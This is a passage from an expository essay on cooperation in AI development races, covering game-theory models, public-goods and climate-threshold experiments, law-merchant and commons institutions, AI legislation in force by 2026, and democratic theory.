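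The model also simplifies the safety threshold, which moves forward at speed g whatever the firms do and without their having to pay for it. In reality, somebody has to do the research that advances it, and firms are tempted to free ride. If they all did, g would fall and both cutoffs would rise. Pacing could then become too slow to be worthwhile because no firm had paid for the research that would have sped it up.

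Perhaps the most important omission in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is error about the risk itself. Both firms know where the threshold is and how the hazard behaves beyond it. Suppose the true effective hazard is 0.9 but one firm believes it is 0.4. By that firm's estimate, racing together is worth 0.417 and pacing together only 0.400. It will race, and neither full transparency nor the threat of renewed racing will stop it. A rival that knows the true hazard would have to persuade it that the hazard is higher than it thinks.

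Mistakes about a rival's progress can do similar damage. Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would not succeed in building one. Better information about the German programme could have removed that reason to hurry. But it would not have settled whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller and his colleagues had shown that this was improbable, but they still worried about it until the first test.

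## What do experiments with people show about cooperation in groups?

Formal models of a race usually assume that players care only about their own payoffs and reason correctly about everyone else's. Researchers have tested these assumptions by paying people to play similar games. They can change one rule at a time and see what difference it makes, which nobody can do with real AI companies. People cooperate more than purely selfish players would, but whether they keep cooperating depends on the rules.

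### Paying to punish free riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) put 112 students in Zurich into groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed gave every member 0.4 tokens, so the group received 1.6 in total but the contributor got back only 0.4. As in the spillover game with ten developers, a player always earned most by contributing nothing. Players earned an average of 41 Swiss francs, then about $32, for a session of about two hours.

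The students played ten rounds under these rules and ten in which they could also punish one another. After seeing what each member had contributed, a player could assign punishment points, each of which took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token and ten points cost 30. Some groups stayed together throughout, while a computer reshuffled the others after every round. The average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows:

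| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The decline without punishment is a common result. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which average contributions started at 40 to 60 per cent of the money available, but 73 per cent of players gave nothing in the final round. The last column of the table is more surprising, because all four players gave everything they had in the last round in five of the ten fixed groups. Everyone knew when the game would end, so a selfish player had no reason to pay for punishment in that round, or to fear it.

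One explanation is that many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do. In an earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) point out that without punishment, conditional cooperators can respond to a free rider only by giving less. This also hurts the other cooperators, who may then give less too, so a few selfish players can end cooperation in a group where most people wanted to cooperate. Punishment lets the cooperators target only the free rider. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat that sustains pacing is a return to racing, which can't be aimed at a single firm. That matters little with two firms, but with ten, a firm that returned to racing to punish one defector would also penalise the eight others that had kept their word.

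In two further sessions without punishment, Fehr and Gächter showed players each person's contribution, but players contributed the same amount as when they saw only the total. AI companies might likewise fail to hold back if they could watch one another but could not act on what they saw.

Punishment also took time to raise earnings. The fixed groups earned less with it than without it for the first three rounds, and more after that. The reshuffled groups earned more with it only in the last two rounds. By the end, the gains were roughly 20 per cent for the fixed groups and 10 per cent for the reshuffled ones. A group with little time before a disaster might suffer the early losses from punishment without seeing the later gains.

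### Punishing the generous

For several years, the evidence on punishment came mainly from the United States and Western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same kind of game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. It now cost one token to take three from another player. The results for nine of the cities show how much they differed:

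| City | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

In five of the 16 cities, the option to punish made no statistically significant difference to contributions. Players everywhere punished free riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had given at least as much as they had, sometimes as harshly as they punished free riders. Herrmann and his colleagues call this antisocial punishment. People contributed less in cities where it was more common (rank correlation −0.90).

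Revenge is the most likely motive for antisocial punishment. Players did not learn who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was a high contributor. In most cities, players who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next. Others may have resented generous players for making them look bad, or wanted to finish ahead of them.

Antisocial punishment was more severe in countries where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations across only 16 groups of students, so they don't establish a cause. The economist Herbert Gintis suggested a link with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* noted that China does not fit, because it had little antisocial punishment despite low scores for political freedom.

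The study gives reason to worry about penalties that AI rivals impose on each other. One government may see export restrictions as a fair response to recklessness, while the government they target sees them as an attack and retaliates. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside effective law enforcement. Rival companies in one country can have that, but rival states mostly lack it.

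### Avoiding a shared disaster

In these games, every extra token does some good. Catastrophes may be different, since a group that does almost enough to prevent one can still lose everything. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) studied this problem in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept their remaining money. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

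A player who paid a fair share of €2 a round would go home with €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid anything, each player would keep an average of €4 when the risk of loss was 90 per cent, €20 when it was 50 per cent and €36 when it was 10 per cent, so paying clearly benefited the group only at 90 per cent. Even then, only about half the groups reached the target. One group in ten reached it at 50 per cent and none did at 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, players did better on average by taking the risk, so those failures were not collective action problems.

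*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reported much better results, at least in some conditions. The experiment put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend €11 of it on poker chips for the group. A student's first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

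When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight groups out of ten reached it. When they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought an average of only 77. Nine of the ten were certain to suffer the disaster, and the tenth had a 93 per cent chance of it. If everyone had bought 20 chips, they would have been safe and each would have gone home with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had bought any.

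This happens because, when the threshold is uncertain, one person's choice usually changes only the probability of disaster. With a known threshold of 150, a player who holds back one chip brings on the disaster if the group would otherwise have bought just enough. With a range of 100 to 200, a player who leaves out all ten expensive chips when everyone else has bought 20 raises the chance of disaster by only 10 percentage points. That player saves €10 and loses an average of €2, but the other nine also lose an average of €2 each, or €18 in all, so the group is worse off. Uncertainty therefore turns the assurance game created by the known threshold back into a prisoner's dilemma.

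The point at which this happens can be calculated. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. If the range of possible thresholds is w chips wide, leaving out one chip raises the chance of disaster by 1/w and adds €15/w to the player's expected loss. Buying the chip is worthwhile if 15/w is at least 0.95, which means w can be at most about 15.8. In general, the limit on w is X/(c − b), where X is each player's loss in a disaster, c is the cost of the last unit of care and b is what that unit returns to whoever pays for it.

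In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this prediction with ranges of different widths, all centred on 150:

| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
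| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The change comes between widths of 10 and 20, as the formula predicts. The three middle rows are new evidence, but the first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups, in which case the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

### A danger point that nobody can locate

There may be a level of capability beyond which AI systems become uncontrollable, but nobody knows where it is. Barrett and Dannenberg's reasoning implies that this uncertainty harms cooperation more than uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be. Unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, real developers would have to give up growth for a margin of safety that might prove unnecessary, and each could tell itself that its own next step was unlikely to cross the threshold.

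The players also had more information than AI developers, who have no agreed odds for where a threshold lies. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that earlier experiments treated an uncertain threshold as a risk with known odds. The players knew that every number in the range was equally likely.

The formula also gives some grounds for hope, because a larger loss makes cooperation possible over a wider range of uncertainty. For ten players to cooperate over a range of 100 chips, the disaster would have to cost each of them €95, about three times everything they had. No experimenter could impose that, but loss of control over AI might be that bad in proportion to the cost of preventing it. The people making the decisions would have to believe it was that bad, though, and a chief executive who expects bankruptcy at worst has less reason to hold back than one who expects to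 die.

Pledges are a poor guide to what people do under this kind of uncertainty. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, players pledged an average of nearly 16 chips each but contributed fewer than eight. They told Barrett and Dannenberg afterwards that they had used their pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute. An AI company could likewise promise to be careful mainly to encourage other companies to be careful.

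Better measurement of the danger might help if it arrived in time. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested this in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people in groups of six. As in Milinski's similar set-up, each player started with $40, and players lost 90 per cent of their remaining money if their group fell short of the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five of the ten rounds, some of the groups that knew only the range unexpectedly learned that it had narrowed to $84–156 or to $108–132.

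Only the narrower warning increased cooperation, and even that did not reliably prevent the disaster. Tests for dangerous capabilities are the nearest equivalent in AI. They would probably have to locate the danger quite precisely to change what developers do, and by then the developers might already be in the habit of racing.

Companies or governments could instead agree on a limit of their own, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training a model, so that everyone would know what the limit was. But unlike crossing the threshold in the laboratory, exceeding this limit would not by itself cause a disaster, so somebody would have to penalize those who exceeded it.

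### Small groups and large ones

Large groups can fail even when every member's contribution is essential, as Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) showed in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest level chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

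This is a weakest-link game, and nobody can gain by free riding. Yet in groups of 14 to 16 people, the lowest choice fell to 1 within a few rounds and stayed there. Most pairs who played several rounds together settled on 7. Larger groups require more trust, as in the all-or-nothing game. With one partner, choosing 7 is worthwhile if the partner is at least as likely to choose 7 as 1, but with 14 others acting independently, each has to be about 95 per cent likely to choose 7.

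Large groups can coordinate better if they start small. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) began with pairs, who coordinated easily, and gradually added players until there were 12. Some of these groups kept their effort well above the minimum, whereas groups that began with 12 people did not. It was important that newcomers had seen how the existing members behaved. An agreement between two or three AI companies, with a public record of compliance, might therefore be a better start than an invitation to the whole industry. But Weber controlled when newcomers joined, whereas a new AI competitor can appear at any time and need not join the agreement.

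Communication also helps. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups of ten succeeded in 18 of 20 games when they knew the threshold, and each of the two failures happened because one player gave far less than promised. Only two of 200 players did this, so the players were about 99 per cent reliable, above the 94 per cent that the all-or-nothing game with ten developers required. Van Huyck's large groups could not exchange proposals or pledges. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found, in an experiment with groups of 3, 7 and 11, that even very limited communication could help.

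Dividing a large group may be another way to keep the advantages of a small one. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* compared nine players acting as one group with nine divided into three subgroups. The results supported Elinor Ostrom's view that many smaller decision-making centres can manage a shared problem. For AI, this might mean companies in each country agreeing among themselves before their governments attempt a wider agreement.

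### Exercises about an AI race

A few exercises have put people in the roles of AI companies and governments. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play rival states and technology firms over several imagined years, deciding what to research, whom to deal with and how much to spend on safety. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) described 43 of these games, held over four years. They reported that races tended to destabilise the imagined world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements but struggled to keep them in place. Theft of AI systems and sudden crises could overturn their plans.

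These games include things that laboratory experiments leave out, such as unequal teams, secrecy and bargaining between a government and its own companies, but they are much weaker evidence. The findings come from the facilitators' experience rather than from comparing games played under different rules. The designers decided in advance how dangerous a race would be, so a bad ending partly reflects their assumptions. The games were also played before the systems and incidents of 2026, which might have changed how players judged the risk.

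More recent exercises have much the same limits. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when they wrote *AI 2027* (2025), a fictional account of a race between the United States and China. The exercises helped them work out what each side might plausibly do next, but were not designed to measure how often people in that position would cooperate.

### From students to companies and states

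The participants in most of the laboratory experiments were students playing for about the price of a good meal. Even among students of similar age and class, average contributions in the same game were 18 tokens in Boston and fewer than 6 in Athens, so there is little reason to expect either number from a company's board. The effect of a change in the rules is more likely to hold outside the laboratory, especially when self-interest explains it.

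By that standard, the result about uncertain thresholds should transfer fairly well, because it requires only that players notice when caution costs them more than it saves them, and companies employ people to make such calculations. Costly punishment is less certain to transfer. Fehr and Gächter found that free riding angered cooperators, and they thought this anger made the threat of punishment credible. A company's directors may be just as angry with a reckless competitor, but they answer to shareholders, who would bear the cost of punishing it.

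Organisations also act through representatives. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a version of the climate game in which players chose others to decide for them. They picked people who used extortion, which here means holding back contributions so that the other side must make up the difference or lose everything. This can secure cooperation, but on unequal terms, and if two representatives both try it, the result may be disaster. A government that voters chose for its toughness would be in a similar position to these representatives.

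Real players also have unequal resources. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave group members different starting sums, from €20 to €60, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also studied richer and poorer players. Both found that the burden was shared unfairly, and in the second the poorer players contributed disproportionately. Olson had expected the members with the most at stake to do so instead. If the laboratory result held for AI, smaller developers might make larger sacrifices for safety relative to their means, while frontier companies, whose restraint matters most, did less than their share.

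In the punishment games, a computer also reported every contribution accurately and imposed every penalty immediately, so nobody could hide a token or refuse to pay a fine. AI companies have no such system. They would first have to agree on what counts as taking care, and then find a way to observe it.

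## How does law make cooperation possible, and can it do so for AI?

Outside the laboratory, law can do much of what the computer did in the punishment experiments. It can set penalties that outweigh the savings from carelessness, and it can publicly define what counts as careless, so that many people respond to a breach in the same way. McAdams (2000), in *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law*, complained that economists had looked almost entirely at the first effect. The second matters for AI because it can work even where no government can impose a penalty.

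### Penalties and expectations

A penalty changes payoffs. In the spillover game with ten developers, a fine of more than 2 for carelessness makes care the better choice, but only if developers expect to be fined. If the authorities caught only one breach in ten, the fine would need to be more than 20.

A rule that binds every competitor removes the penalty for being careful. The developer that loses 2 by taking care alone gains 7 if a law makes all ten developers take care. A company that asks for regulation but won't slow down by itself is therefore not necessarily hypocritical.

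People sometimes follow a law even when there is no penalty for breaking it. McAdams imagines a country where drivers have no convention about which side of the road to use. If the government announces that everyone should drive on the right, each driver expects the others to do so and keeps right to avoid a crash. The announcement creates a focal point, an option that stands out so clearly that people expect one another to choose it.

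A focal point might solve the all-or-nothing game, where developers need only good reason to expect one another to take care, but it can't solve the spillover game, where even complete trust doesn't help. McAdams is cautious about how far his theory goes, noting that the experiments he reviews did not specifically concern law and that private organisations can create focal points too.

### Punishing together

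Hadfield and Weingast (2011) use the second effect in *What is Law?* to explain how people could enforce rules without a government. In their model, two buyers each purchase a good from the same seller in every period. The seller can save money by cheating one of them, and a buyer can retaliate only by refusing to deal with the seller for a period.

Suppose a seller charges each of two buyers 100, a proper delivery costs the seller 55, and income next period is worth 90 per cent of income now. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 55. If only that buyer stays away next period, the seller loses a profit of 45, worth 40.5 today, so cheating is still profitable. If both buyers stay away, the lost profit is worth 81 today, which is more than the 55 saved. In general, for a price P, a delivery cost c and a discount factor δ (here 0.9), a joint boycott deters the seller but a lone one does not when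 c is between δP/(1 + δ) and 2δP/(1 + 2δ), or between about 47 and 64 in this example.

But the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. One may object to a late delivery that the other thinks acceptable, and neither can reliably predict the other's judgement. They need an institution to classify conduct as right or wrong for both of them. Hadfield and Weingast's examples of such institutions range from village elders to the United States Supreme Court. In the model, the institution doesn't need the power to punish.

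The other buyer joins the boycott even though she gives up a purchase that would have benefited her. If she didn't join, the first buyer would conclude that joint boycotts were over, and the seller could then safely cheat either of them. She has this reason to join only if the shared rules protect her too and are likely to last. Hadfield and Weingast think this explains why people expect law to be general, stable, impersonal and open to new kinds of complaint.

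Their result relies on the assumption that a boycott fails unless every buyer joins. Among hundreds of buyers, one could quietly keep buying without changing the outcome, like a member of one of Olson's latent groups. Still, the hospitals, banks and governments that buy AI do face the difficulty the model describes. Each may have its own idea of which developers are reckless, and without a public standard they are unlikely to refuse the same one at the same time.

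### The law merchant

Merchants who trade over long distances may never meet the same partner twice. Weingast had earlier studied this problem with the economists Paul Milgrom and Douglass North. Their 1990 paper, *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled a system inspired by the medieval "law merchant", a commercial code that private judges supposedly administered without state help.

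In each trade, two honest merchants earn 1 each, and two cheats earn nothing. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the partner suffers a loss. If nobody can learn how a stranger behaved in the past, everyone cheats. The judge changes this in six steps:

1. Before trading, each merchant can pay the judge a fee, Q, to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment on record.
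2. The two merchants trade, and each behaves honestly or cheats.
3. A victim can appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he paid for the enquiry first.
4. If the complaint is true, the judge orders the cheat to pay damages, J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses, and nobody can force him.
6. The judge records any refusal, and later partners who enquire will learn of it.

Merchants cheat or refuse to deal with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so refusing to pay costs a merchant all his future profits. The system works if

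(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C),

where δ is the value today of 1 earned in the next trade and f(x) is what it costs a merchant to hand over x, including anything lost on the way. On the left is the value of future trade, which must be at least the cost of paying the judgment. The judgment in turn must cost the cheat at least what he gained, and bring the victim enough to make an appeal worthwhile.

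In the most demanding of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating earns 7 instead of 1, an enquiry costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, an appeal costs 3, and half of any payment is lost in the transfer. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, all future trade is worth 6. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 therefore cancels his gain, and he is just willing to pay it to keep trading. The victim receives 3, which just covers the appeal. A harsher judgment would fail because the cheat would leave the market rather than pay it, and victims who foresaw this would not complain.

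Requiring merchants to pay the enquiry fee before they can appeal removes a temptation to free ride. Checking a partner's record helps to deter cheating against everyone, so a merchant might prefer to leave the checking to others. But if he does, he can't appeal, and his partner will therefore cheat him. When the system works, nobody cheats, and the only running cost is the fee.

A public record of AI developers' breaches could work similarly, with customers refusing to deal with a company that had not made amends. But the cheated merchant knew he had lost money, whereas a customer may never discover that a developer skipped a safety test. Many of the people at risk are not customers, so they have no business to withhold. The threat of lost business, like the threat of renewed racing, would also do little to deter a developer that expects to win permanently.

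### Were there private judges?

Milgrom and colleagues drew on the Champagne fairs, the main centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) re-examined the evidence and found no private judges at the fairs. The counts of Champagne ran four levels of public courts. The fair-wardens, who heard merchants' complaints, were the counts' officials, and by the 1260s they could confiscate goods and imprison people. Towns and the church also ran courts, which foreign merchants sometimes chose instead.

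Edwards and Ogilvie don't deny that reputation mattered. They suggest that merchants paid their debts because a debtor who fled the courts could never safely return to the fairs, which offered business he could not find elsewhere. The incentive is the same as in the model, except that the courts could also use force.

After France annexed Champagne in 1285, its government destroyed the conditions for trade that the counts' courts had created. When a fair opened in January 1297, royal officials arrested all the Flemish merchants and sold their goods for the treasury. The crown also repeatedly extorted money from Italian merchants, and by about 1315 the fairs were in serious decline.

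Historians have also disputed the wider idea that merchants across medieval Europe shared a customary law. According to Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, archival research has so far produced "virtually no evidence" of a universal law merchant. In the medieval period, the term was used only in England, where it referred almost entirely to special procedures for merchants. *One More Time With Feeling* argues that the evidence contradicts both the charge that the law merchant is a myth and the claim that private arbitration always depends on the state. The model still shows that private enforcement is possible, but the sceptics have the stronger case on Champagne, its most famous example, because they can identify the courts there and the government officials who ran them.

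### Lasting commons

Better evidence that people can enforce their own rules comes from fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. In a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), Elinor Ostrom explains why these cases were a puzzle. When a rule limits how much people can fish, everyone who fishes benefits, including those who did nothing to create or enforce it. In theory, people too selfish to limit their own catch should therefore also be too selfish to write rules or police them. Yet field studies found that some groups do write and police their own rules. Their members punish offenders even at a personal loss, and follow rules that require sacrifice as long as they believe most others will.

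Users' rights affect how well they can cooperate. Ostrom's collaborator Edella Schlager found that inshore fishers could organise themselves if they had the right to enter the fishery, take fish and regulate how others used it. The right to exclude outsiders let them do more, while the right to sell their holdings mattered less than economists had claimed. AI developers are free to build models, but they have no right to regulate one another or exclude newcomers.

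In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight features of lasting arrangements. Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles* adds that failed cases usually lack them. AI development does poorly by this standard:

| Feature of lasting commons | AI development |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | There are few frontier developers, but others can enter |
| Fair rules that suit local conditions and match benefits to costs | Developers keep the profits, while outsiders bear much of the risk |
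| People affected by the rules can help change them | Developers can lobby, but most people at risk have little influence |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Companies can keep internal models secret |
| Penalties that start small and increase | These suit minor breaches, but a catastrophe may allow no second offence |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Courts can do this within a country, but not between rival states |
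| Governments that let users organise | Competition law may stop companies from agreeing to hold back |
| Several layers of organisation for large systems | States, countries and the EU make rules, but no layer above them has binding power |

Ostrom identified these features by comparing cases, so a group without them might still succeed. But users of a fishery or forest have often had generations to learn from small failures, and AI developers may not have that chance. Self-government by the developers therefore looks like a poor substitute for public law, though it might supplement the law.

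### AI law in 2026

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) later proposed a form of public law that buyers would help enforce. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with a national government before deploying them in the country. They would disclose, in confidence, each model's size, training data, test results and known risks, but would not have to meet any safety standard. Commercial buyers would face penalties for failing to check that a model is registered, as employers do for failing to check that someone may legally work. This check resembles the merchant's enquiry to the judge. If a serious danger came to light, the government could suspend a model's registration, and every buyer would have to stop using it.

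This would do less about a model that a developer uses only internally, since there would be no buyer to check. It also would not prevent an accident during training. Its main benefit would be to give officials information that, as Hadfield points out, often exists only inside private companies, among people bound by secrecy agreements.

The EU's AI Act already applies to every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order providers to withdraw them, and fine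 providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million, so one such penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. A company might accept that penalty if breaking the rules put it months ahead of its rivals.

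New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act also makes developers register with the state, which partly fills a gap that Hadfield noticed in American law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its main duties have no enforcement record yet. Disclosure rules have an obvious weakness, which is that companies describe their own precautions. Illinois has turned to audits, which address this weakness.

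The laws in California and New York do not specify how careful a developer must be. A company can comply by publishing a less demanding plan than its rivals' and following it, so cautious companies are still at a disadvantage. The EU's Act requires more, but the accompanying code of practice leaves providers considerable freedom to decide which risks are acceptable. These laws therefore only partly remove the disadvantage of being careful. They do more to put companies' promises on record, so that customers, employees and officials can recognise when a company breaks one. There has been little time to enforce these laws, so their terms are a better guide to their likely effect than their enforcement record.

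The state laws also face opposition from the federal government. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but in December President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Companies have some reason to prefer a single set of rules, since Hadfield counts over 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures by mid-2025. A federal standard could bind all American developers equally. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, careful developers would lose what little protection they have against careless ones.

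### Leniency, capture and delay

An essay in Just Security, written while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, argues that most governments worry more about regulating AI too much than too little, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. If each government relaxes its rules to attract developers, they would be in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, and all of them may end up with less safety than they wanted.

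The danger is smaller when a law applies to sales, because a company can't escape the law by moving its laboratory and would have to give up the customers. As in the law merchant model, a company will obey as long as access to the market is worth more than the cost of complying, so the EU, with its large market, has far more influence than a small country. However, a sales rule does little to control a model that a company trains abroad and keeps for its own use.

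Companies may also shape the law to suit themselves. Just Security suggests that the largest developers ask for regulation partly because they hope friendly rules will strengthen their position and raise their competitors' costs. Officials who depend on those developers for technical knowledge are poorly placed to resist. One remedy is to exempt smaller companies from the main duties, as California does. Another is to give officials their own source of information, which is the purpose of Hadfield's registry. Rules that drive out competitors might improve safety somewhat, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that an industry with fewer firms spends less of its resources on speed. But customers would probably pay higher prices, and the surviving companies would have more political power.

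Hadfield also proposes letting private companies compete to provide regulatory services. Competition seems to have helped at the Champagne fairs, where Edwards and Ogilvie think rivalry between courts encouraged fair judgments. But those courts needed to attract creditors as well as debtors. If AI developers could choose their own regulators and the public had no say, the regulators would compete to please only the developers.

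Law is also slow. The EU introduced its AI bill in 2021, had to revise it hastily after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and could not fine the providers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Waiting has some justification. Just Security recalls a dilemma that David Collingridge described about half a century ago. A technology is easy to control at first, when nobody knows what harm it will do, but hard to control later, when the harm is clear. He advised keeping decisions flexible or reversible instead of trying to predict every harm. Registration that officials can suspend would follow this advice by letting them respond to a new danger without waiting for a new law, though it would not help with irreversible harm.

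### No court above states

The fair-wardens of Champagne faced a version of this problem whenever a debtor left the county. From about 1260 they wrote to the authorities where he was living, asking them to make him pay. After at least three letters, the wardens could threaten to ban everyone under those authorities from the fairs. In 1299–1300 they threatened London's merchants with a ban because the mayor had decided that a Florentine in the city did not owe a disputed debt. The method gave foreign governments a reason to cooperate, but it was not always enough. Florence once answered that it was too busy, and London put the wardens off for seven years.

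A government today could similarly close its market to AI companies from any country that refused to regulate them. Small countries might give way, but the United States and China would find it harder to sway each other this way, because each has a large market of its own and may regard AI as essential to its security. Just Security discusses an international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, that would share the benefits of AI with countries that promised not to turn it into a weapon. But the nuclear agency's founders could still see the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nuclear weapons need specific materials and are hard to hide. Governments agree much less about what a dangerous AI system is, and an agency could not get them to punish a breach together until they agreed on what counted as one.

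## Can democracy turn public concern about AI into action?

In a democracy, a law that binds every AI developer has to come from elected officials. By September 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, yet The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* noted that calls for federal action had so far produced little. Whether this is a failure of collective action depends on what voting can do for a large group and on what its members want.

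### Why losers accept the result

The political scientist Adam Przeworski described democracy in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) as a system in which parties lose elections. He argued that the losers obey, even when they could fight, because they may win later and waiting is usually better than fighting.

Suppose a term in office is worth 1, and a party values each term at 80 per cent of the one before it. A party that has just lost an election, but has an even chance of winning each later one, can expect future terms worth 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8² + …), or 2. If it had a 50 per cent chance of seizing power now and keeping it for good, the attempt would be worth 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …), or 2.5, minus its losses from fighting. It therefore accepts defeat if those losses would exceed 0.5. A party that expected never to win again would accept defeat only if they would exceed 2.5.

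A vote on AI policy can bind people without persuading them. The resulting law can slow down even a firm that thinks the danger is small, and the firm has reason to obey if it can campaign for repeal at the next election. That reason disappears if the losing side thinks the winners will use advanced AI to stay in power permanently.

### Many judges, shared mistakes

Voting can also pool what people know. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the chance that a majority is right is about 84 per cent with 101 voters and above 99.9 per cent with 1,001.

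The result fails when voters make the same mistakes. Suppose that on half of all questions the public evidence is good and each voter is right 65 per cent of the time, while on the other half it is misleading and each is right only 45 per cent of the time. The average voter is still right 55 per cent of the time, but a majority of 101 is now right only about 58 per cent of the time. A majority of a million would be right only about half the time, because it would almost always be right when the evidence was good and almost always wrong when it was misleading.

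Voters depend on a few companies for much of what they know about advanced AI, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. The Knight Institute's *The Democratic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* raises a deeper worry, that AI systems can shape people's preferences as well as their beliefs, which would make it hard to say what the public wanted in the first place. Condorcet's theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a precaution would reduce accidents, so it doesn't help with preferences, such as how much growth people should give up for safety.

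The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting method can always combine people's rankings of three or more options, such as racing, pacing and stopping, into one consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions: no one person dictates the result, an option that everyone prefers to another ranks above it, and the group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two. An election can therefore settle what a country will do, but there may be no single collective will behind the result.

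### Acting together against a ruler

The two buyers who boycott a dishonest seller resemble the citizens in an earlier model from Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997). In that model, a ruler decides whether to take something from either of two groups of citizens. Each group then decides whether to challenge him, and a challenge succeeds only if both take part.

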